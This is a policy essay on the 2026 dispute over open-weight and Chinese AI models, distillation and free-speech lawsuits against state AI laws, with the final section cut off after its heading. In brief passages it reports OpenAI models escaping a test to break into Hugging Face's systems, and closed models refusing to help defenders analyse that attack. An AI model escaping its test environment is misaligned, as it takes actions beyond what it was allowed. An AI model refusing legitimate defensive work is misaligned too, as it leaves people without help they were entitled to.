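On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models. Lawfare reported that Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 27 July, so much of the argument that followed was about a model that nobody outside the company could download yet.

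On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might restrict Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. They had also discussed an official warning and an order that would make American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who disliked regulation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to the Entity List, but the administration had held back for fear of raising tensions with Beijing (The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

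David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, explained the dispute differently, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' anonymous sources said that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell whether it applies to Anthropic, OpenAI or another lab.

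Other officials focused on Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable by training on Fable's outputs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 23 July, an evaluation by British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were well below those of other frontier models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). This weakened the case for treating that model as an emergency. But the same week, news emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

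The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came out on Friday 24 July. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised it, and it had 235 signatories by early August. Google and OpenAI, which both sell mainly closed models, signed over the weekend. On Monday Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote open models for cyber defence, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reply.

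### The letter's appeals

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not mention China, Moonshot or Kimi, although officials were discussing Chinese models. The signatories defended open weights in general and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Leaving out Chinese models made it easier to appeal to American leadership, since a request to let Americans keep using them would have been harder to present as patriotic. It also let American developers of open models sign without defending their cheapest competitors.

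The signatories begin by recalling that the open-source pioneers of the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control, and that their work now supports most of the internet. This history is good evidence that a shared technology can create enormous commercial value, but it is weaker evidence about safety. A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and correct it, but no one can read billions of parameters that way. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and study its internals, but they usually cannot see the data it was trained on. Microsoft's own interests have also changed since 2001, when its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer". The company now rents out computers that run Linux.

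On competition, the signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among model developers, clouds and chip makers, which lowers prices. Customers' behaviour supports the point about prices. The two House committees that spent seven months investigating American use of Chinese models found that businesses chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. But the committees also report that the leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). If so, prices may rise. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees had little incentive to play down the problem, since one of them exists to scrutinise the Chinese Communist Party, and they drew partly on classified briefings that readers cannot check.

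The letter appeals to "sovereignty" to argue for customers' control over their own technology. The signatories use the word first for an organisation's freedom from a single supplier and then for America's independence as a country. The argument is sound for organisations, as Anthropic's customers learned in June when they lost access to two models without warning. But the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so many customers will rent it from Microsoft, Amazon or Google and depend on a cloud company instead of a developer.

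For countries, the argument depends on who developed the model. An American hospital that runs Kimi on its own machines keeps its patients' data in-house, but Moonshot decided how the model behaves. The House chairmen used the same appeal to argue the other side, saying that a company that adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". Beijing has an interest in that influence. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open releases put Chinese technology into businesses around the world and may send customers to Chinese cloud services. Open releases also suit Chinese start-ups, which need attention from investors and lack the chips to serve every user.

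The letter's appeal to security is its most contested. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that more testers will find more faults, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Both sides cited the break-in at Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used an open model. Nvidia called this proof that defenders must be able to run advanced AI themselves. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. They argued that open models would reach the same level within months, and that nobody could then trace or destroy every copy of a dangerous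 one. The incident supports Nvidia's complaint about refusals, but closed developers could fix that problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access, whereas no one can reverse an open model's release.

Amodei disputed the letter's claims about defence, saying he was not persuaded that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. This slightly overstates the signatories' position, since they wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His example is still serious. A model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute, and better models for defenders would not remove that delay.

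Evidence from the autumn made the cyber risk look larger than it had in July. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been thought too dangerous for general release. The House committee that relays this report does not name the developer in its foreword, and any American frontier developer would gain from alarm about a free Chinese rival. The US standards institute found, more modestly, that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks. None of this evidence shows how many attacks open models helped to prevent, which would be much harder to count.

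### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student gains part of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model.

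The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. They described distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", and said that targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful extraction. Willison found this support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter. It is awkward for OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. As in the copyright dispute, the word "learning" makes the practice sound harmless but leaves open who needs permission.

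The parties were closer in principle than they sounded. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Amodei said he agreed with the letter that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response. They disagree about where legitimate distillation ends. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would let the government sanction foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, supported the bill overall but objected that it defined extraction largely by breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms often ban harmless conduct, and a company can rewrite them at will, so each developer would partly decide what the government punishes. The think tank proposed requiring both deliberate account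 fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

Anthropic used stronger language. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, and the company had earlier accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing it to Claude on an industrial scale. "Theft" is a frame as well as an accusation. Using false accounts and hidden connections is deceptive, and most people would condemn it regardless of copyright. But a customer who breaks a contract has not necessarily stolen anything, and it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in text that a model wrote without a human author. Anthropic itself had trained on books without their authors' consent, and a judge had found that training lawful. The company's position is consistent if it objects to fraud and to strengthening a hostile state, but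 much less so if it objects to learning from other people's work without permission.

China's commerce ministry denied the charge, saying the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry has an interest in denying them, but the American officials had published little that outsiders could check. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who might have been expected to press the accusation, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT.

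Brockman also called distillation "definitely a technical issue", and a report from Anthropic in October gave that view some support. Anthropic said new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text that others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and acknowledged that it would lose some revenue and inconvenience some honest users. If those figures are right, developers can prevent much of the harm themselves, which weakens the argument for broad new penalties. Anthropic replied that extraction would move to companies with weaker defences unless those companies acted too.

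### What each side sells

The table shows how four policies would probably affect each group's revenue, estimated from what the companies sell. Large companies belong in more than one row.

| Group | Ban on Chinese open models | Tighter chip controls on China | Crackdown on distillation | Mandatory testing of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Some lost demand | Lost sales | Little effect | A loss only if developers release fewer models |
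| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Lost hosting fees, partly replaced by other models | Fewer Chinese customers, more chips for everyone else | Little effect | Costs for any frontier models of their own |
| Western open-weight developers, such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection | A gain, because their cheapest rivals disappear | A gain | A loss if the rule covers methods they use | A loss if a model fails and they cannot release it |
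| Companies that use models, such as DoorDash and Coinbase | Higher costs | Little direct effect | Higher costs if cheap models get worse | Perhaps slightly higher costs |
| Closed developers that signed, OpenAI and Google | A gain for their models | A gain for their models | A gain | Costs, and less competition from open models that fail |
| Anthropic | A gain | A gain | A gain | Costs, and less competition from open models that fail |

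Nvidia's interest is the simplest, since it gains from more models whoever makes them, and by Zhou's account it has put about $800 million into Reflection, an American open-weight developer. DoorDash, Coinbase and SpaceX would not have wanted to replace cheap Chinese models. DoorDash was one of three companies that the House committees investigated for using them. Coinbase's head, Brian Armstrong, had publicly recommended them as a way to cut costs, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. SpaceX, another signatory, was buying the owner of Cursor, a coding tool with one product built on Kimi (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*).

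A few signatories had little to sell. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models for research, had supported openness long before Kimi K3 existed. Companies fund the Linux Foundation through membership fees, so it is not independent of the industry, but one could have predicted its position from its record alone.

The late signatures are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google, two of the main sellers of closed models, signed the statement that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models compounds the risk. Signing did them little harm, although it looks like a statement against interest, a claim that harms the person who makes it if others believe it. The letter committed no one to releasing anything, both companies already published smaller open-weight models, and adding their names to a list of more than 200 was unlikely to lose them customers.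 Refusing might have harmed them, given the criticism that Anthropic received.

Few commentators attacked both camps by name, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* came close. It argued that how a company makes money can help predict its position, and concluded that the industry was dividing "along economic lines". It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that cheap open models could reduce their margins. Economic interest predicts the positions of Nvidia and Anthropic well, but not those of OpenAI and Google, unless their signatures were for show. It is also a poor predictor for American open-weight developers, who might have gained from a ban aimed only at China.

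### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's statement, signed by Amodei, began by saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop criminals or foreign armies, because neither is a legitimate American business. "It would protect US AI companies from competition," he added, "but that has never been my goal."

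The admission deserves some weight because it helps Anthropic's critics and damages any future campaign for such a ban. But Anthropic gave up fairly little by making it. Sacks had already made the same point in public, many companies that buy AI services opposed a ban, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that one would be nearly impossible to enforce once people could download the weights. No one can check Amodei's statement about his own goals.

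Amodei's argument against a ban also overlooks a risk to businesses that use Chinese models. He considered attacks by people who use the models, but the House committees worried that the models might contain security flaws or behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A ban on business use would reduce that risk. It would also deprive Chinese developers of American customers, which might slow the progress he fears most.

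He supported three measures instead: tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Each would probably help Anthropic against its competitors. Chip controls make it harder for Moonshot to train and serve models, and distillation rules protect what Anthropic sells. But supporting chip controls also puts Anthropic at odds with Nvidia, which supplies it and has agreed to invest in it.

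Mandatory testing is the measure most likely to affect open models in general. Suppose a rule allowed the release of a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks only if users could not remove its safeguards. Anthropic could pass by monitoring its customers and blocking dangerous requests. An open-weight developer with an equally capable model would probably fail, because users could strip out its safeguards. The rule would then in effect ban the most capable open models. Amodei responded that testing should establish whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, that might make them safer. He would also exempt less capable models, including those of most start-ups and academics. The effect on open models therefore depends on the pass mark, which he did not propose.

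This does not make testing a bad policy. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes much the same argument for it, and would require every model to pass in order to get market access. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objected to leaving open models out of federal reviews. A rule that applies equally to Anthropic's own models is also easier to defend as a principle than a ban on its rivals.

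Anthropic's consistency is disputed. Amodei wrote that he had held these views for many years and had set them out in an essay six months earlier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a shift in the company's main complaint about open weights, from intellectual property theft to safety. Both accounts can be true, since a company may hold several concerns and stress whichever is most persuasive at the time. Choosing what to stress in this way is framing, and the signatories also did it when they wrote about American leadership and left out China.

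### Decisions by December 2026

The administration did not ban open-weight models. Early in August it agreed on a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The signatories got what they had asked for, though Sacks and others inside the government had wanted it before the letter.

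Restrictions on Chinese models were still pending. Zhou reported that as of mid-October the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the distillation bill in April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*), and four senators from both parties introduced their own version in August (U.S. Senate, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

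A real restriction seemed most likely to come through government purchasing. A section of the Senate's defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to use models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from theirs. An American product built on Kimi could therefore lose military customers. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 20 November the two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of all federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also called for an American open-weight initiative (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such an initiative would suit Meta, Reflection and Nvidia.

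Anthropic got part of what it wanted on chips when the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

Beijing could still settle the question of Chinese models by itself. Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July speech but also called for security and control, and Webster concluded that the government had not decided how to balance them. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would leave American companies with the versions they had already downloaded.

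## Free speech claims against AI laws

Releasing a model's weights means publishing a computer file, and American courts began to treat some computer code as speech in the 1990s. AI companies have since used that idea against laws on deepfakes, chatbots and training data, often presenting them as censorship. But the First Amendment does not protect every business that deals in words or pictures. A company has to persuade a court that the law affects speech, and then that a strict test should apply.

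### How courts choose a test

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, which could cover posting it online. Bernstein sued with EFF's help, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled in Bernstein v. United States that source code is speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999 and found the licensing rules unconstitutional, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The case is well known, but its rulings do not bind other courts.

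Later judges pointed out that code also performs functions. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a lower court's ban on distributing it because of what it did when run. AI output is even harder to classify because no person writes each sentence or draws each image. Lawyers disagree about whether it is anyone's speech and, if so, whose, since the user supplies a prompt, the developer has shaped the model, and readers have their own right to receive information.

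If a court finds that a law regulates speech, it then asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speech conveys. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral, while a ban on using loudspeakers for political messages is content-based. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, and few survive it. Laws that compel speech usually face a demanding test too. But since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement, governments have needed much less justification to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell.

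| How the court classifies the law | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates a product or conduct, not speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Survives |
| It makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts about its product | A reasonable link to an aim such as preventing deception, and no undue burden | Often survives |
| It burdens speech regardless of content | A substantial interest, and no burden on much more speech than necessary | Often survives |
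| It restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Usually fails |

A court can uphold or strike down the same law depending on how the judge classifies it. A state's lawyers will call an image generator a product, while the company's lawyers will call it a means of expression. The frame the judge accepts determines how much the state has to prove.

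### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In spring 2026, Minnesota's legislature passed the first US ban on AI "nudification" with only one vote against. The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users make a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not visible in the original picture. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone access, download or use such a tool. The money goes to services for victims of sexual assault and abuse, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban* (Stan, 2026).

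Legislators had heard from three women targeted by the same man, a friend of theirs. One testified that he had made pornographic images and videos of more than 80 others. Another said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt while trying to recover and warn the other victims.

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It had a lot of money at stake because it makes Grok Imagine, an image generator, and was already facing investigations on three continents and a class action over sexual images of children. xAI argued that the law was a content-based ban on speech and that it was overbroad. The overbreadth doctrine lets a party challenge a whole law because it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately forbid. A party whose own conduct the state could lawfully punish can still bring this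 challenge, because other people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of the penalty. In 2024 the US Supreme Court made such challenges harder by telling judges to weigh all of a law's applications, not just the troubling ones.

xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, as TechSpot reported. That is the maximum, and a court could order far less, but a company can't plan on a court's leniency. The law also imposes strict liability, which means that a company can be liable even if it did not know about an image and had tried to prevent it (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers strictly liable for obscene books, because a cautious bookseller would stock only what he had read. An image generator may have the same incentive to refuse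 anything close to the line.

The state's fullest reply is the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state's lawyers argued that Grok Imagine is a tool and that any speech belongs to the people who use it, noting that xAI itself described the results as images "that users create". They added that xAI could not speak for those users, since it forbids nudification and has sued people for it. That last argument is awkward for xAI, but it applies only to abusive users. Someone who wants a harmless picture that the law forbids has much the same interest as xAI in overturning the law.

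The lawyers also argued that the law was content-neutral because it targeted harm rather than ideas. This argument seems weaker, because whether the law covers an image depends on what the image shows.

Some of the state's answers confirm how broad the law is. xAI complained that it would forbid images that people consent to, and the state's lawyers replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. They accepted that the law covers images in which the tool puts a clothed person in a Speedo. In response to xAI's example of a politician drawn as a shirtless strongman, they first said that a satirist could use Photoshop instead. They then said that the law exempts parody altogether because it covers only images realistic enough to deceive, in which case the satirist would not need to switch to Photoshop.

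Minnesota already had a model for a narrower law. Its supreme court had upheld a 2016 law against sharing private sexual images, even though the judges treated the images as protected speech and applied strict scrutiny. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, describes the features that led the court to uphold it.

| Feature | 2016 law, upheld in 2020 | 2026 nudification ban |
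|---|---|---|
| Consent | Covers only images shared without it | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | The person must share the image intentionally | Strict liability |
| Conduct | Sharing an image | Letting a user make one, even if nobody else sees it |
| Exemptions | Seven, including journalism, medicine and education | None of these; spares images that depend on a human creator's own skill |
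| Who pays | The person who shares the image | The company that supplies the tool |

The state had a serious argument for going further than the 2016 law. According to testimony its lawyers cited, more than half of victims do not know who made the images, so a law aimed at the person who shares them often cannot be enforced. xAI's own figures for 2026 included 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI was policing its service, but also that a great deal of abuse was happening under the existing laws. This supports making toolmakers responsible, but it does not explain why the ban should cover images that people make of themselves.

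Both sides chose their examples carefully. The state's lawyers opened their brief with child sexual abuse material, which was already illegal and which a much narrower law could have targeted. xAI wrote about colouring pages and restored family photographs, which the ban does not cover. Neither set of examples helps much in judging the disputed cases, such as a woman asking for a picture of herself in a bikini.

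### What the September ruling decided

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case went on. He relied on three of the four factors that judges normally consider when deciding on such a preliminary injunction: whether the challenger will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that compares with the harm to the other side, and what the public interest requires. He did not rely on the fourth factor, whether the challenger is likely to win.

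xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank wrote that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", in passages quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker. Anyone who cites the ruling as proof that such bans are constitutional is therefore wrong.

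Frank's view of the delay has some support. Minnesota also banned prediction markets that spring, effective the same date, and opponents sued early enough for a judge to rule before the ban took effect. In February the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, had refused to block the state's election deepfake law because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

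Masnick (2026) objected in *Judge* that three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional challenge, and that Frank had relied on a case in which the challengers waited six years. If the law does restrict lawful speech, much of the loss falls on users, who did not cause the delay, and neither side's timetable resolves that problem. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had already changed Grok in response to the law by the time of the ruling.

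xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*), but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit did so, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI's speech claim was strong, or only that Frank had made too much of the delay. Their order is no more a ruling on free speech than his was.

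The appeal was still under review in early November. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thought it might settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. If it did, a state could write the required state of mind into laws on AI output other than nude images.

### A good claim from a bad claimant

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology policy site Techdirt, called nudification apps bad and said that people should shun Grok for undressing women and children. But he also called Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional". He warned that a badly drafted law would let Musk pose as a martyr, and that if courts struck it down, people might conclude that the apps were acceptable.

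Masnick's argument rests on the text of the law and the 2020 decision, and readers can check both without trusting him or Musk. His conclusion is unsurprising because Techdirt has defended broad speech rights for decades, but it favours a company he despises. He also criticised xAI's conduct in the case, noting in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the company had said it would have to restrict Grok's features once the law took effect, but had announced no changes when it did.

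The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February but opposed the law after it passed, saying the final version failed to balance free speech against the needs of victims. Siding with Musk on this subject is unlikely to make a civil liberties group much more popular, which suggests that the objection is sincere. But Masnick reasonably asked why the group had not worked out its view before supporting the bill.

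Some critics overstated the threat to individuals. Reason headlined a 2026 article *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies*, but the $500,000 penalties fall on whoever provides the tool. Ordinary users would lose a feature, which is a real but much smaller harm.

The US Justice Department also filed a statement on 18 August, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The statement took no position on the injunction, though headlines described it as backing xAI. It argued that the Minnesota law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The second argument is about economic policy and has little to do with whether the law violates anyone's right to speak.

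### Chatbots, disclosures and election deepfakes

Minnesota's lawyers cited Garcia v. Character Technologies, the best-known case on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on Character Technologies' chatbot service. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, partly because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

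People on both sides have read too much into this ruling. Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and she allowed the company to assert its users' rights later. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, had filed a brief supporting an early appeal. FIRE (2025) presented the case as one of many in which the threat of civil liability endangers speech, and cited its work on Donald Trump's lawsuit against the pollster Ann Selzer as another example. Because FIRE applies the same argument to a pollster and a chatbot company, it is probably not taking direction from the company. The two cases may still differ in a way that matters, since Selzer published a poll under her own name and no one at Character Technologies had chosen the words that Garcia's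 son read.

xAI's challenge in California concerned disclosure. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. xAI sued three days before that date, arguing that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to block the law. He saw no sign that it required xAI to give opinions about its data, which made it look more like an ordinary factual disclosure.

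In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for X, another Musk company, in its challenge to a law that made social networks report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought those reports would force X to give opinions on contested questions rather than just disclose facts. A state that wants its transparency law to survive a court challenge therefore has good reason to ask companies only for facts about what they did. The ruling also explains why companies try to describe a list of datasets as an expression of their views.

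Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to make certain disclosures. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that Colorado was trying to make it change what Grok says to suit the state's views, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. This gave xAI much of what it wanted, but no court had ruled on its First Amendment claim.

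Kohls v. Bonta produced the clearest ruling on speech. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and Musk shared it with his followers. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September 2024 he signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls sued at once. Judge John Mendez blocked most of one law within weeks, and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He found that the law restricted political speech based on its content and that California had less restrictive options, such as answering false videos with true information. He also struck down a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

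Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, with much less success. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit, which faulted a legislator for delay in the same case, left the law in force for now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains that the challenge continues. X has also sued over the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune that he was "almost positive" courts would strike it down, and that people should separate the free speech issue from their opinion of Musk. He argued that platforms facing criminal penalties would remove anything that might be a deepfake, including lawful posts.

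Mendez ruled against California's law because it covered political speech, which courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. The state's real interest in honest elections and Newsom's political interest in being seen to answer Musk had little effect on the result. A law against non-consensual nude images has a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge, as Minnesota's 2016 law shows.

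### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic used the First Amendment in a different way. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic publicly refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

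Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the government was punishing it for what it had said. To rule on this retaliation claim, a court must decide whether Anthropic's public statements caused the punishment. It does not have to decide whether code or AI output is speech, because the public statements plainly were. The government answered that this was a contract dispute and that the military can choose its suppliers. That would have been a good answer if the Pentagon had only ended the contract, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

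Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had probably retaliated illegally and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

Anthropic's refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and a good deal of other business, which is some evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. The refusal also brought it admiring publicity and new customers, though it could hardly have counted on those beforehand. EFF filed in support of Anthropic, but EFF has opposed mass surveillance for decades and would have sympathised with Anthropic's position anyway, so the filing is only weak evidence of EFF's commitment to free speech.

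### Escape from regulation or protection for users

Critics of these lawsuits argue that companies are using speech rights to escape rules that other businesses obey. Nearly everything an AI company sells consists of words, images or code, so if judges applied strict scrutiny to all of it, a state could struggle to require a safety warning or hold a company liable for a defective chatbot. Legal scholars compare this to the early twentieth century, when the Supreme Court struck down limits on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. The comparison fits xAI's California case, in which a duty to summarise training data became a question of the company's right to silence, but not Anthropic's case, which involved no ordinary regulation.

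The reply is that an overbroad law harms people no matter who challenges it. A company facing $500,000 penalties has far more reason to spend years in court than a person who wants to make one lawful image. If courts ignored constitutional defects because the claimant was rich or unpleasant, few people would be left to raise them. Individuals do sometimes sue, as Bernstein did, but he had help from EFF's lawyers.

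These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a court can strike down a ban for covering consensual images without exempting AI companies from liability in general. Holding a company responsible for a death, as Garcia's lawyers tried to do, is very different from banning a category of pictures.

Musk's companies have not consistently defended other people's speech. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group published research critical of the site. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. In January 2026 the group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Minnesota's lawyers cited that estimate to defend the ban.

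xAI's record is a good reason to doubt that it sued Minnesota on principle, though the law's lack of any exception for consent is still a defect. Minnesota could test xAI's sincerity by passing a narrower ban, limited to images made without consent and to companies that knew of the abuse or ignored it. xAI has told the court that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading such images, so it would have much less to object to.

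## Federal override of state AI laws and the 2026 elections

xAI sued three states over three AI laws within seven months. A federal law overriding state AI laws could have made all three lawsuits unnecessary, and much of the industry has wanted one since 2025. Supporters of override say that a "patchwork" of state laws is unworkable and will help China win the AI race. Opponents appeal to states' rights and to the protection of children and artists. By December 2026, Congress had debated override for a year and a half without enacting it, and both camps had spent heavily on the midterm elections.

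### From the moratorium to the December 2026 bills

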